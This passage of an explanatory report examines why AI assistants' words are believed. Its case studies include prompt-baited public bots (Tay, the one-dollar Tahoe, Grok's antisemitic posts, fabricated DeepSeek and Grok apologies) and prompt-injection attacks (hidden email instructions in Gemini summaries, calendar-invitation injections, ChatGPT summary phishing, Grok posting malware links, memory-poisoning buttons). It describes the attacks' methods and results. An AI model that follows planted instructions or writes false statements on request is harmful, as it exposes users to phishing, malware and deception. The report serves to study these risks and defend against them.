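Relying on an assistant can be reasonable. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

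If Marta's assistant usually protects her from false advertising, she is right to trust its answers more than the heater company's claims. The company then profits from a habit that is otherwise good for her.

AI assistants have a weaker record on some subjects. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. They conclude that even models that can reason at length and search the web need curated evidence to check political claims reliably. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to publish on. Some of the models misidentified footage from other places as coming from Iran or Israel,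 and others mistook AI-generated political banners for real ones.

Yet people turn to assistants during breaking news, when few other sources have reported the facts. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Many users were asking it about events in the Middle East, and five days later Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged them to use Grok to check any post. With fewer reports to contradict it, a false answer from an assistant may well increase belief most at such times, although none of these studies measured that.

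### An experiment that would measure added belief

None of the experiments described above used a hijacked assistant, and none compared an assistant's false claim with the same claim from someone who stood to gain by it. The experiment would not be hard to build. Researchers could invent a harmless product, say a desk lamp, so that nobody has an opinion of it and nobody can buy it. They would put up a closed test website that praises the lamp, plant instructions in it, and save the answer that a real assistant gives after reading it. Then they would divide participants at random into five groups:

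- The first group reads only a neutral description of the lamp.
- The second reads the seller's claim on the seller's page.
- The third reads the assistant's wording on the seller's page.
- The fourth reads the assistant's wording as the assistant's answer.
- The fifth reads the claim in what look like independent reviews.

Everyone then rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100 percent. Added belief is the fourth group's average minus the second group's. The third group separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the name, and the fifth shows how much an attacker could have gained by faking reviews instead. The first group gives a baseline, which matters because people may believe the claim less when it comes from the seller than they would if they were only guessing. In that case, part of the added belief would come from the assistant removing suspicion of the seller.

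If answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the researchers need about 565 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The total is roughly 2,800 people, fewer than Costello and colleagues recruited. Finding out whether the effect differs by five points between Republicans and Democrats would take about four times as many. For claims people already have views on, researchers could manage with fewer participants by measuring each person's belief before and after. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) measured trust in headlines this way, having participants check them with chatbots of opposite political leanings.

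Marta and the other parents also need separate tests. Marta put her own question to an assistant she had chosen, while the others read an answer pasted by a friend, so their belief depends on how far they trust Marta as well as the assistant. Some participants should therefore type a question and receive the answer, while others see it secondhand. All of them should learn the truth at the end, which would probably undo any false beliefs, given the finding that corrections undo the effect of a misleading AI.

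Such an experiment would measure the value of a successful hijacking. To measure the value of an attempt, researchers would have to run the assistant afresh for each participant and count everyone, including those whose assistant ignored the planted text or warned them about it. Participants who were warned would probably trust the seller less than if the seller had simply advertised.

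## Prompting a chatbot into a public statement

The simplest way to make an assistant state something is to ask for it. The heater company could tag a public bot such as @grok and ask why its heater has become parents' first choice for a child's bedroom. The question assumes the claim is true, and a bot that answers it as asked will supply reasons. The company can then share the reply without the question. Anyone with an account can do this, without hidden text or special access.

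Users normally want a model to follow their instructions. If Marta asks her assistant for a letter complaining about the heater, she expects a complaint, not a balanced review. She also knows the letter isn't the assistant's opinion, because she asked for it. Someone who sees only the text can't tell whether the assistant was answering a question or writing what it was told to write.

Some requests dictate the words. A leading question leaves more of the wording open but assumes the conclusion in its premise. A user can also ask for a kind of text whose form determines most of its content. An apology, for example, has to admit a fault and promise to do better, so a model asked for one will write that promise even if nobody has decided to change anything.

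An assistant that usually declines such requests gives the operator less protection than it might seem to. Suppose it produces the wanted reply with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 60 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. In a private chat, nobody else sees the failures. Anyone can see them on a public account, but thousands of users may each try once without coordinating, and people share only the most striking reply.

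Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reach anyone besides the person who asked. The audience in the cases below therefore came mostly from screenshots and news reports. A forged screenshot could reach the same people with less effort, but a reporter who checks a genuine public reply will find it on the assistant's own account, which seems to confirm the story.

### From Tay to DPD

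Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts that included praise of Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Some had typed "repeat after me" followed by the words they wanted it to post. Microsoft took Tay down, apologized, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

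In September 2022, users found a similar weakness in a Twitter bot belonging to remoteli.io, a site for remote jobs. The bot used a language model to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. People tweeted about remote work, told the bot to ignore its earlier instructions, and gave it new ones. One tweet got it to accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The operator took the bot offline.

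The next well-known target was a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The bot agreed and called its reply a legally binding offer. The dealer removed the bot. Whether such a statement can bind a chatbot's operator is a legal question.

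A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a parcel using the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It couldn't help, so he asked it to swear and to write a poem about a useless chatbot. He also got it to describe DPD as the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update, and it switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

Bakke and Beauchamp posted their prompts along with the chatbots' replies because the joke depended on them, so nobody had reason to conclude that DPD considered itself the worst firm in its business. These cases embarrassed the operators, but the added belief, in the terms of the previous section, was probably close to zero. It is larger when people see the reply without the prompt.

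### DeepSeek's apology to Wang Yibo

In early July 2025, several Chinese media outlets reported that the company DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo for falsely linking him to a corruption case. The company had issued no apology. Its chatbot had generated the text, which also cited a court judgment that didn't exist.

*AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination*, a page in the OECD's AI incident monitor, collects Chinese articles, about thirty of them dated July 4 alone, each with a machine-written summary. A headline on the Chinese portal Sina cites an official denial for the finding that fans had induced the AI to produce the false information. The summary of a July 7 article in 36Kr, a Chinese business news site, also describes fans using the chatbot to create the statement. Another summary mentions people feeding it fake evidence, and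 that article's headline blames infighting between fan groups. These accounts agree that fans were responsible, but they name no individual and the summaries are second-hand, so the explanation is not established.

If that account is correct, the people who asked for the apology presumably wanted to clear Wang's name. The chatbot had already produced false statements tying him to the case, according to the same 36Kr summary. An apology from the company would have been a strong rebuttal, and the chatbot could write one in seconds. Media outlets reported the apology without checking with DeepSeek, and the story reached the trending searches. The correction came quickly, at least in the press. A July 4 headline on the news site Phoenix reads, in translation, "today, many people were fooled". The Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily was more worried that chatbots would later absorb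 the mistaken reports and repeat them as news.

The name made the mistake easier, because "DeepSeek apologizes" can refer to a company or a chatbot, and a headline doesn't have to specify which. An apology is also unusually believable, because admitting fault normally harms a company's reputation or its position in court, so people assume it wouldn't do so lightly. A chatbot faces neither consequence, so its admission isn't evidence in the same way.

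Even someone who has seen the whole conversation can mistake a chatbot's statement for the company's. Jingshi Live Streaming's *Netizens claim DeepSeek promised compensation of 3000 yuan due to incorrect information* (2025) describes a user whose search through DeepSeek turned up an invented research result and research team. The user complained to the chatbot, which generated an apology and an offer of compensation, and then went public because the money hadn't arrived. The report rests on one person's social media post, but the misunderstanding is natural. A complaint to a company's chatbot looks like a complaint to the company, and customers reasonably expect the reply to come from someone with the power to pay.

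People have also used screenshots of DeepSeek's answers for profit. In February 2025, Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* reported that a twelfth company listed in mainland China had to deny working with DeepSeek. False claims of such partnerships had been pushing up Chinese share prices, and DeepSeek's chatbot was repeating them. 经济日报's *莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具!* ("Don't let AI become a tool for market manipulation"), a commentary in China's Economic Daily, describes the scheme. Groups of accounts spread a rumour across investment forums so that chatbots would pick it up. They then asked a chatbot about it, circulated screenshots of the answer, and sold their shares at the higher price. The commentary reports that investors had traced the rumours to organized accounts, but doesn't identify anyone.

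This scheme needed planted sources as well as a question, since the chatbot had to find the rumour somewhere. In the screenshot, DeepSeek appeared to confirm a fact about its own business, on which its chatbot might seem the best possible authority. An investor who would have ignored an anonymous forum post could therefore believe the rumour, even though the chatbot had taken it from the same forums.

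### Grok's antisemitic posts

Unlike DeepSeek's chatbot, Grok answers in public, so users don't need screenshots to show others what it said. Scammers have used this to get malicious links posted under Grok's name, though they did it with planted text. The trouble in July 2025 came from both users' requests and changes xAI had made.

On July 4 Elon Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. By July 8 Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

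In one chain of replies, users played a larger part as the exchange went on. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok's reply drew attention to the surname with the phrase "every damn time", a stock antisemitic remark about Jewish names. Neither Czopek nor NPR reports that anyone had asked Grok to comment on the name. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok spelled out the stereotypes in further replies.

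Someone then asked which historical figure of the 20th century would be "best suited to deal with this problem". This leading question assumed that Jews are a problem somebody should deal with, but it didn't suggest a name. Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why he would be effective, the reply described rounding people up and putting them in camps. Elsewhere on X, neo-Nazi accounts openly goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. Nobody seems to have requested Grok's first remark, but by the end users were asking for almost exactly what it posted.

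On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. A few days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. xAI said the update ran for about 16 hours and made Grok prone to echoing the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

The two explanations are compatible, since an update that makes a bot echo people gives a hostile user more control over it. But they have different implications for responsibility, because strangers will always ask leading questions and only xAI could decide how readily Grok went along with them. The timing also counts against xAI, because hostile users had been able to tag Grok for months before this flood of posts, which came within days of the changes. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that one sentence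 in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change how it responds. A cleaner test would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without each change. This would also show whether the "politically incorrect" line or the upstream code mattered more, which the public explanations leave unclear.

Two months earlier, without being goaded, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. xAI blamed the unauthorized prompt change described earlier. Anyone who saw the question and the answer together could tell that the user hadn't asked for this. The Hitler reply is harder to interpret. The user supplied the premise, but in a screenshot that leaves out the question, the whole thing appears to be the bot's idea.

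Some people on the far right were delighted. "Incredible things are happening," wrote Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists. Extremists could already publish these opinions on Gab, but on X the opinions now came from an assistant that many users treated as a fact-checker.

Grok's account posted twice more that evening. The first post, at about 6 p.m. Eastern time, called the earlier remarks "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". That explanation is doubtful, since xAI didn't replace Grok 3 with Grok 4 until the next day, and the post reads like something the bot generated. The second, about an hour later, reads like a statement from staff. It began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" and said xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Czopek attributes both to Grok, and readers of the account had little except the phrasing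 to tell them apart.

### A heartfelt apology and a defiant one

The same confusion arose again about six months later over a more serious matter. In late December 2025, users on X were getting Grok to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in underwear or swimwear. On December 28, Grok produced and posted a sexualized image of two young girls.

A user then asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok expressed deep regret, acknowledged a failure in safeguards and a possible breach of US law, and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". It signed the note "Sincerely, Grok". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* found that someone in the replies below had asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one. In it, Grok called the image "just pixels", suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off, and signed off "Unapologetically,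 Grok". Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic *Star Wars* character.

Many news outlets reported the remorseful version. Parker Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) collects the headlines. Newsweek's described Grok as apologizing, and Reuters's began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. Lorenz's *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (2026) adds The Hill, The Guardian and several local television stations. The phrases Reuters and CNBC quoted don't appear in the heartfelt apology, so they probably came from another reply. Lorenz notes that some of Grok's replies were remorseful and many doubled down.

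The apology was partly accurate, since the bot had posted the image and anyone could confirm that from its public output. But it also said that xAI was reviewing the matter, and nothing suggests that the bot had any information about what people inside the company were doing. The only answer Reuters got from xAI was an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk on January 2 and found no official acknowledgement (*xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*, 2026). Days later, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a WIRED analysis that Techdirt quotes.

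Readers of the headlines could therefore have believed that xAI had found the fault and was fixing it. That impression was useful to xAI, although there is no sign that xAI arranged it. The person who asked for the apology may not have meant to fool anyone, since the request was public. The reply became misleading when reporters repeated it without mentioning the request.

### Why the words pass for a statement

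The request matters most because it largely determined the reply. The chatbot apologized when asked for an apology and was defiant when asked for defiance, but neither reply showed that it had been requested. If the apology had opened with "Here is the apology you asked for", reporters would have found it hard to present as a confession. Assistants often begin with a line like that in a private chat, but a short public post reads better without it, and a user can crop it from a screenshot.

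The replies also looked like complete statements. Grok's apology had a salutation, a date, an admission and a signature, and DeepSeek's had a court judgment. Editors look for these details when deciding whether a statement is real. In a human document, they take some effort and expose the writer to contradiction, so they are weak evidence that someone stands behind it. A language model produces them as part of the format. The Chevrolet bot's offer, by contrast, repeated Bakke's silly phrase, which made it obvious that someone had prompted the bot to say it.

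Odd chatbot replies often became news stories because reporters had nobody else to quote. Microsoft and DPD explained themselves, so reporters could set a company statement beside the chatbot's output. In January, reporters received only an automatic email from xAI. In the Wang Yibo case, the reports appeared before the denials, and a call to DeepSeek might have stopped the reports. An attacker could exploit this gap by asking a company's bot for an official-sounding position on a Friday night, before the press office has one.

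### Whether to quote the bot

Techdirt argues that Grok cannot apologize because it only generates content, and calls the coverage a failure to understand basic technology. Molloy makes a similar argument and adds that such headlines help the company, because if the blame goes to Grok, nobody presses the executives who decided how it would work. She would have written a headline saying that xAI had answered reports of child abuse images with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

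Some outlets covered the apology partly correctly. Ars Technica reported that it came at a user's request and that xAI hadn't posted it, but the article's first sentence still said Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. Engadget put the word "apology" in quotation marks. Reuters later changed its headline and, according to Techdirt, improved the report.

Fewer people have defended the reporters who quoted Grok. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Lorenz quotes, expressed some sympathy for those who had asked the company for comment, been brushed off, and had only Grok's reply to go on. They can also be defended on the grounds that the company's own product wrote the post, on an account the company runs. Lorenz compares quoting Grok to quoting the headlines in a Google search as Google's official response, but Grok's reply, unlike those headlines, wasn't written by other people.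 A company that puts a bot in public under its own brand has little reason to complain when people notice what it posts. Nobody disputes that the July posts about Hitler were news, although a language model generated those too.

The July posts were news because they showed how the product behaved. The January apology did too, and a reporter could fairly have written that Grok generates remorse or defiance on request. But the apology was not good evidence of anything beyond the product's behavior, such as what xAI knows or intends. To report on that, the outlets needed a source at xAI or some sign of a change in the product, and they had neither.

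The critics' emphasis on sentience seems misplaced for the same reason. A recorded message regretting a delayed train is the railway's apology because somebody at the railway chose to play it. An intern is sentient, but one who wrote an apology on a dare wouldn't have committed xAI to anything. Grok's apology wasn't a company statement because nobody at xAI had decided on it. By that standard, "Legacy Media Lies" was a company statement even though a machine sent it, since someone at xAI had chosen the words and set them as the reply to journalists.

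Readers can't easily apply this standard when one account posts both company statements and chatbot replies, as @grok did in July. After that, people had reason to think a message from @grok might come from xAI itself. The company had therefore made it easier for reporters to mistake the January apology for an official statement, although the thread under the apology already contained the defiant version.

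## Text planted in what an assistant reads

The people who got apologies and a one-dollar car out of chatbots typed the requests themselves. When an attacker plants text, the user has asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of an email, and doesn't know anyone else is involved.

Suppose someone sends Marta a fake parents' newsletter with a few lines of hidden instructions, and she presses the button that summarizes it. The mail program copies the whole message, including the hidden lines, into the model's context window. The model writes a summary and, if it follows the hidden instructions, adds whatever the attacker wanted. The program then displays the result in the panel where Marta always sees her assistant's summaries.

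The attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of working on one recipient is a product:

P = P(delivered) × P(asks) × P(follows) × P(displayed) × P(believes)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is about 0.4 percent, or roughly 430 people deceived for every 100,000 emails. Ordinary phishing also depends on delivery and belief. Planted text adds steps between the two that can fail, but the attacker accepts this because people may be much more likely to believe words that appear in the assistant's panel.

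### A false warning in an email summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 10, 2025) describes such an attack, which a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, a Mozilla program that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI. The attack used an email containing harmless text and an invisible passage made to look like an administrator's instruction. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini summarized the harmless text, then added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. An attacker answering that number could ask for the password.

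Gmail showed the hidden passage as blank space, but Gemini received the underlying code. The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to catch. The warning was also more credible because it seemed to come from Google. A stranger's email about a compromised password looks like a scam, but users would expect Google to know because it runs the account. DeepSeek's chatbot was credible for the same reason when it seemed to confirm facts about DeepSeek's own business.

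Figueroa rated the risk moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would still have to request a summary and act on it. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and this one worked despite the defences Google had published since.

Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, reports that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in an attack. This is some evidence that no one had, since Google runs both Gmail and Gemini and could look, but Google did not describe a search. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognize such prompts and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped this demonstration, which used a phone number.

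### Invitations that Gemini read aloud

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put their text in the title of a calendar invitation. They tested it on their own accounts, against the Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. To trigger the attack, the user only had to ask about upcoming events. A main model plans the work and passes jobs to specialized agents, each with a separate context. But the calendar agent has to return the events it finds to the main model, so the attacker's title reached that model along with the real appointments.

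In one demonstration, Google Assistant read out a false medical result followed by abuse, including a wish that the user would die. In another, the user thanked the assistant for reading the calendar, and it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link. The assistant had already answered the calendar question, so the user had little reason to connect the advice with an invitation. Nassi and colleagues point out that the link could just as easily lead to a phishing page. They expect people to trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message, though they didn't test this.

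Other demonstrations used Gemini's permissions to open a window, switch on a boiler and stream video of the user over Zoom. An attacker needs only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation. The researchers assume that most people let anyone send invitations to their calendars. A stricter setting would still accept invitations from known senders, such as a colleague or a former partner.

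They rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from car security. The impact of each is its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is an average of six factors, including the skill and equipment an attacker needs. A grid then combines the two into a risk. These are the ratings for the four scenarios in which the attacker mainly wants the assistant to say something:

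| What the assistant says | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Promotion of a product | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| A phishing link | Critical | Likely | Very high |
| False information | Negligible | Very likely | Low |

According to the abstract, 73 percent of the threats are high risk or above. In the list of ratings, ten of the 14 threats are, which is 71 percent. The 73 percent figure fits if video streaming, which worked through both an invitation and an email, counts as two threats.

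Nassi and colleagues gave false information the lowest rating because they considered only its effect on the user's mood. Even on that basis the rating is doubtful, since their text calls the effect minor, which would make it a medium risk on the grid. Life-threatening outcomes count as critical under the same method, so a false claim that a recalled heater is safe in a child's bedroom could belong at the top of the scale, because someone might act on it. They did not demonstrate the false-information attack themselves, and relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

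Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on February 22, 2025. In a statement that Google asked them in June to include, the company said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products, and said it had fixed the issues. The researchers estimate that their proposed set of defences would lower every risk to medium or less, but they did not test this. Asking for confirmation can keep a window shut, but it doesn't help against a spoken recommendation, which reaches the user as soon as the assistant says it.

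### Account alerts in ChatGPT's summaries

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, showed the trick working in a web browser rather than an email inbox. Researchers added instructions to a project's description on the code-sharing site GitHub, opened the page in Firefox and chose the menu option to have ChatGPT summarize it. ChatGPT summarized the project correctly, but below the summary it displayed an alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. The same thing happened with an ordinary web page, so the problem wasn't specific to GitHub.

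The accurate summary probably made the alert more convincing, because the user could check the summary against the page. ChatGPT's interface also helped the attack by making the planted link clickable and loading planted images automatically, without labeling them as coming from the page. One of the images was a QR code, and a victim who scans it with a phone loses the browser's protections against suspicious addresses. Loading an image also reveals to its owner the reader's IP address and when ChatGPT produced the answer.

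Permiso considers how the interface displayed the link a bigger problem than the model following planted text. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the planted text, or if the interface had shown the link as plain text and marked it as coming from the page. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, which only passed the page along.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29, and OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce it. A fuller report on May 1 was marked not applicable and then a duplicate, so someone else had apparently reported the issue earlier. Permiso's timeline ends with publication and mentions no fix. The published report doesn't say which model was running or how often the attack failed, and it offers no evidence that criminals have used the attack.

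The attack closely resembles the one on Gemini ten months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) adds that Permiso had also influenced Microsoft Copilot's email summaries in March. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

### Grokking

In September 2025, Nati Tal, the head of the security research group Guardio Labs, exposed a method criminals were already using to spread links through Grok. X let advertisers put text, images and video in promoted posts, but not links. To get around this, advertisers promoted videos with adult content and hid a malicious link in the small "From:" field under the player, which X apparently didn't scan (The Hacker News, 2025). They then tagged Grok in a reply and asked where the video came from. The reply came from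 another account, according to ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025). Grok could read the field and replied with the full link, as SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) explains.

Tal named the method "Grokking". He reported it to X, according to the news site ForkLog.

The field contained an address rather than a command, and Grok correctly answered a question that any curious viewer might ask. Training Grok to ignore hidden instructions would therefore have made no difference, and a filter for them would have found none. The weakness was in X's rules, which kept links out of the ads but let Grok post the same links directly below them. eSecurity Planet's *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware* says X trusted Grok as a system account. Like Hardy's compiler, Grok had a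 permission that the person making the request lacked.

The attackers used Grok's compliance authority, because X accepted the link when Grok posted it. They may also have gained its epistemic authority. Many people ask Grok whether posts are true, and they could easily assume it had checked a link before posting it. But someone who wants to see more of an adult video might click a link from anybody, and the reports don't include the number of clicks or infections.

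The Hacker News puts the reach of the promoted posts at hundreds of thousands of impressions, and eSecurity Planet says it could run into the millions. An impression means that X displayed the ad to someone, who may never have opened the replies. Even so, the attackers had paid for an audience before asking the question, whereas the replies that Bobek and colleagues studied rarely had one.

### One reader or a whole audience

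The false warning in Gmail would reach one person at a time. In the invented numbers above, the model follows the hidden lines one time in five, so four out of five people who ask for a summary get one without the warning. On X, the attacker can keep asking until Grok posts the link, and a single post is seen by everyone who opens the thread afterwards.

Attacks are easier to catch when the output is public, though. Grok's replies were public, so Tal could see them, and X can remove a reply for every reader at once. If Gemini shows a false warning to 200 people, each sees it only in their own mailbox, and most probably won't know whom to tell. The lack of known attacks through private summaries is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a lack of known attacks through public posts would be.

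An attacker's message is also less likely to be challenged in a private summary than in a public post. Other users can reply to a post on X to warn that its link is malware, but a summary panel has no replies, and the user asked for the summary partly to avoid reading the original.

### Conversations shared from the assistant's own site

A private conversation can become public when a user shares it by link, and criminals have exploited this. On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for a way to clear disk space. A ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation, both on the assistants' real websites, appeared near the top of the results. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and pasted the command it recommended into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command installed AMOS, malware that steals passwords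 and cryptocurrency.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes the page as a real ChatGPT conversation that an attacker created and pushed up the search rankings. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes the placement to ads. Huntress found the same kind of result for several similar searches, so the attackers were targeting anyone with a full disk.

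The attacker gets the text from the assistant beforehand, as Bakke got his offer of a car, and the assistant's site then displays it to people who never saw how it was produced. The attack therefore doesn't depend on what the model does when the victim arrives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* says that a user can share a single response without the rest of the conversation, so a link can leave out the request, as a cropped screenshot does. According to the FAQ, people can recognize an authentic link by the start of its web address, which identifies the company hosting the page but not the person behind its contents. The FAQ also advises them to make sure that the link comes from a source they trust.

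By May 2026 attackers could use pages that did not look like conversations. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the company Push Security, describes a notice on ChatGPT's own site that blamed heavy traffic for an outage and told visitors to download the desktop app. An attacker had built it with a ChatGPT feature that turns code into a working page. The download button led to a fake copy of OpenAI's download page that supplied malware. Many victims reached the notice through search ads after searching for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it. Two buttons at the top, for showing the code and remixing it, were the main visible signs that a user had made the page.

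Push also found shared conversations on Claude's site that posed as an installation guide from "Apple Support". The campaign was still running when Maharaj published. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency response team later issued a warning, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026). Huntress documented one infection in detail and Push saw the fake notice at several customers, but neither company estimates the total number of victims.

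The outage notice relied on a different kind of trust than the cleaning instructions did. People following the instructions in a shared chat had to believe that ChatGPT knows about Macs, while visitors who saw the notice only had to believe that OpenAI was describing the state of its own website, which they were in fact on.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported on February 10 that companies were trying to add themselves to these memories. Their websites and emails offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

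Suppose Marta presses such a button in October, on the heater company's article about winter safety. She gets a decent summary and forgets about it. In December she asks which heater to buy, and her assistant has a saved note that this company is an authority on heating children's rooms. The company no longer needs white text on its product page. If the answer seems odd and she checks every source the assistant cites, she won't find the saved note that caused it.

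The prompt also arrives as Marta's own message, because she pressed the button. Even a system that perfectly separated the user's words from those of a web page would treat the company's sentence as hers. This is close to direct injection, except that the victim sends the text. Marta could have read the prompt, since the assistant displays it and the full link appears when she hovers over the button, but people press such buttons to read less.

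Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI.

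These were real attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people pressed the buttons or how many assistants saved the text. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Most assistants let users see and delete saved text, but that helps only people who suspect something, and a note calling a company a trusted source doesn't look like an attack.

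These companies hid their request to be saved as a preferred source behind an offer to summarize. Asking visitors openly would just have been advertising. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant learns to trust a whole website, it may extend that trust to the comments and forum posts strangers leave there, an effect the companies may not have intended.

### Planted instructions on the open web

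In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The true share is probably higher, since the search could find only wording similar to known attacks.

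Site operators had planted about 81 percent of the instructions on their own sites, as the heater company did. Visitors had planted under 2 percent, in comments and the like. Many of the instructions were meant to protect content or detect bots. In a larger set that included two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 1,500 attempts to manipulate reputations among some 15,400 instructions. One site had 540 pages telling AI systems that it was the authoritative source on a topic and that they should trust no other.

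Most of this text doesn't work. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize such pages, the models followed the instructions at most 8 percent of the time, a rate reached by smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which gives a model clues about what each piece of text is, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. The demonstrations by Permiso and by Nassi and colleagues succeeded because the researchers wrote text for one product and could revise it until it worked. Most website owners instead copy a standard phrase, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the cases.

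Google ran a similar scan. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its finding that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most came from individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks and didn't use the advanced methods found in recent research. Google left social media for a later study, so the scan didn't cover posts like the ones where advertisers had hidden links for Grok to find.

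## Material planted in the sources an assistant searches

The heater company could also praise its own product on a parents' forum under an invented name, without using hidden instructions. Marta's assistant can find the post, treat it as genuine and cite it while working exactly as its developer intended. This is source poisoning. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) class it as an attack on evidence and note that it also threatens AI fact-checkers, because they look things up.

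For the attack to work, Marta's assistant has to read the company's message, so the company must guess which pages the assistant's searches will return. The company can't see Marta's question, and the assistant may turn it into a dozen differently worded searches. But Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that on many topics these pages are easy to guess.

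### The same few pages

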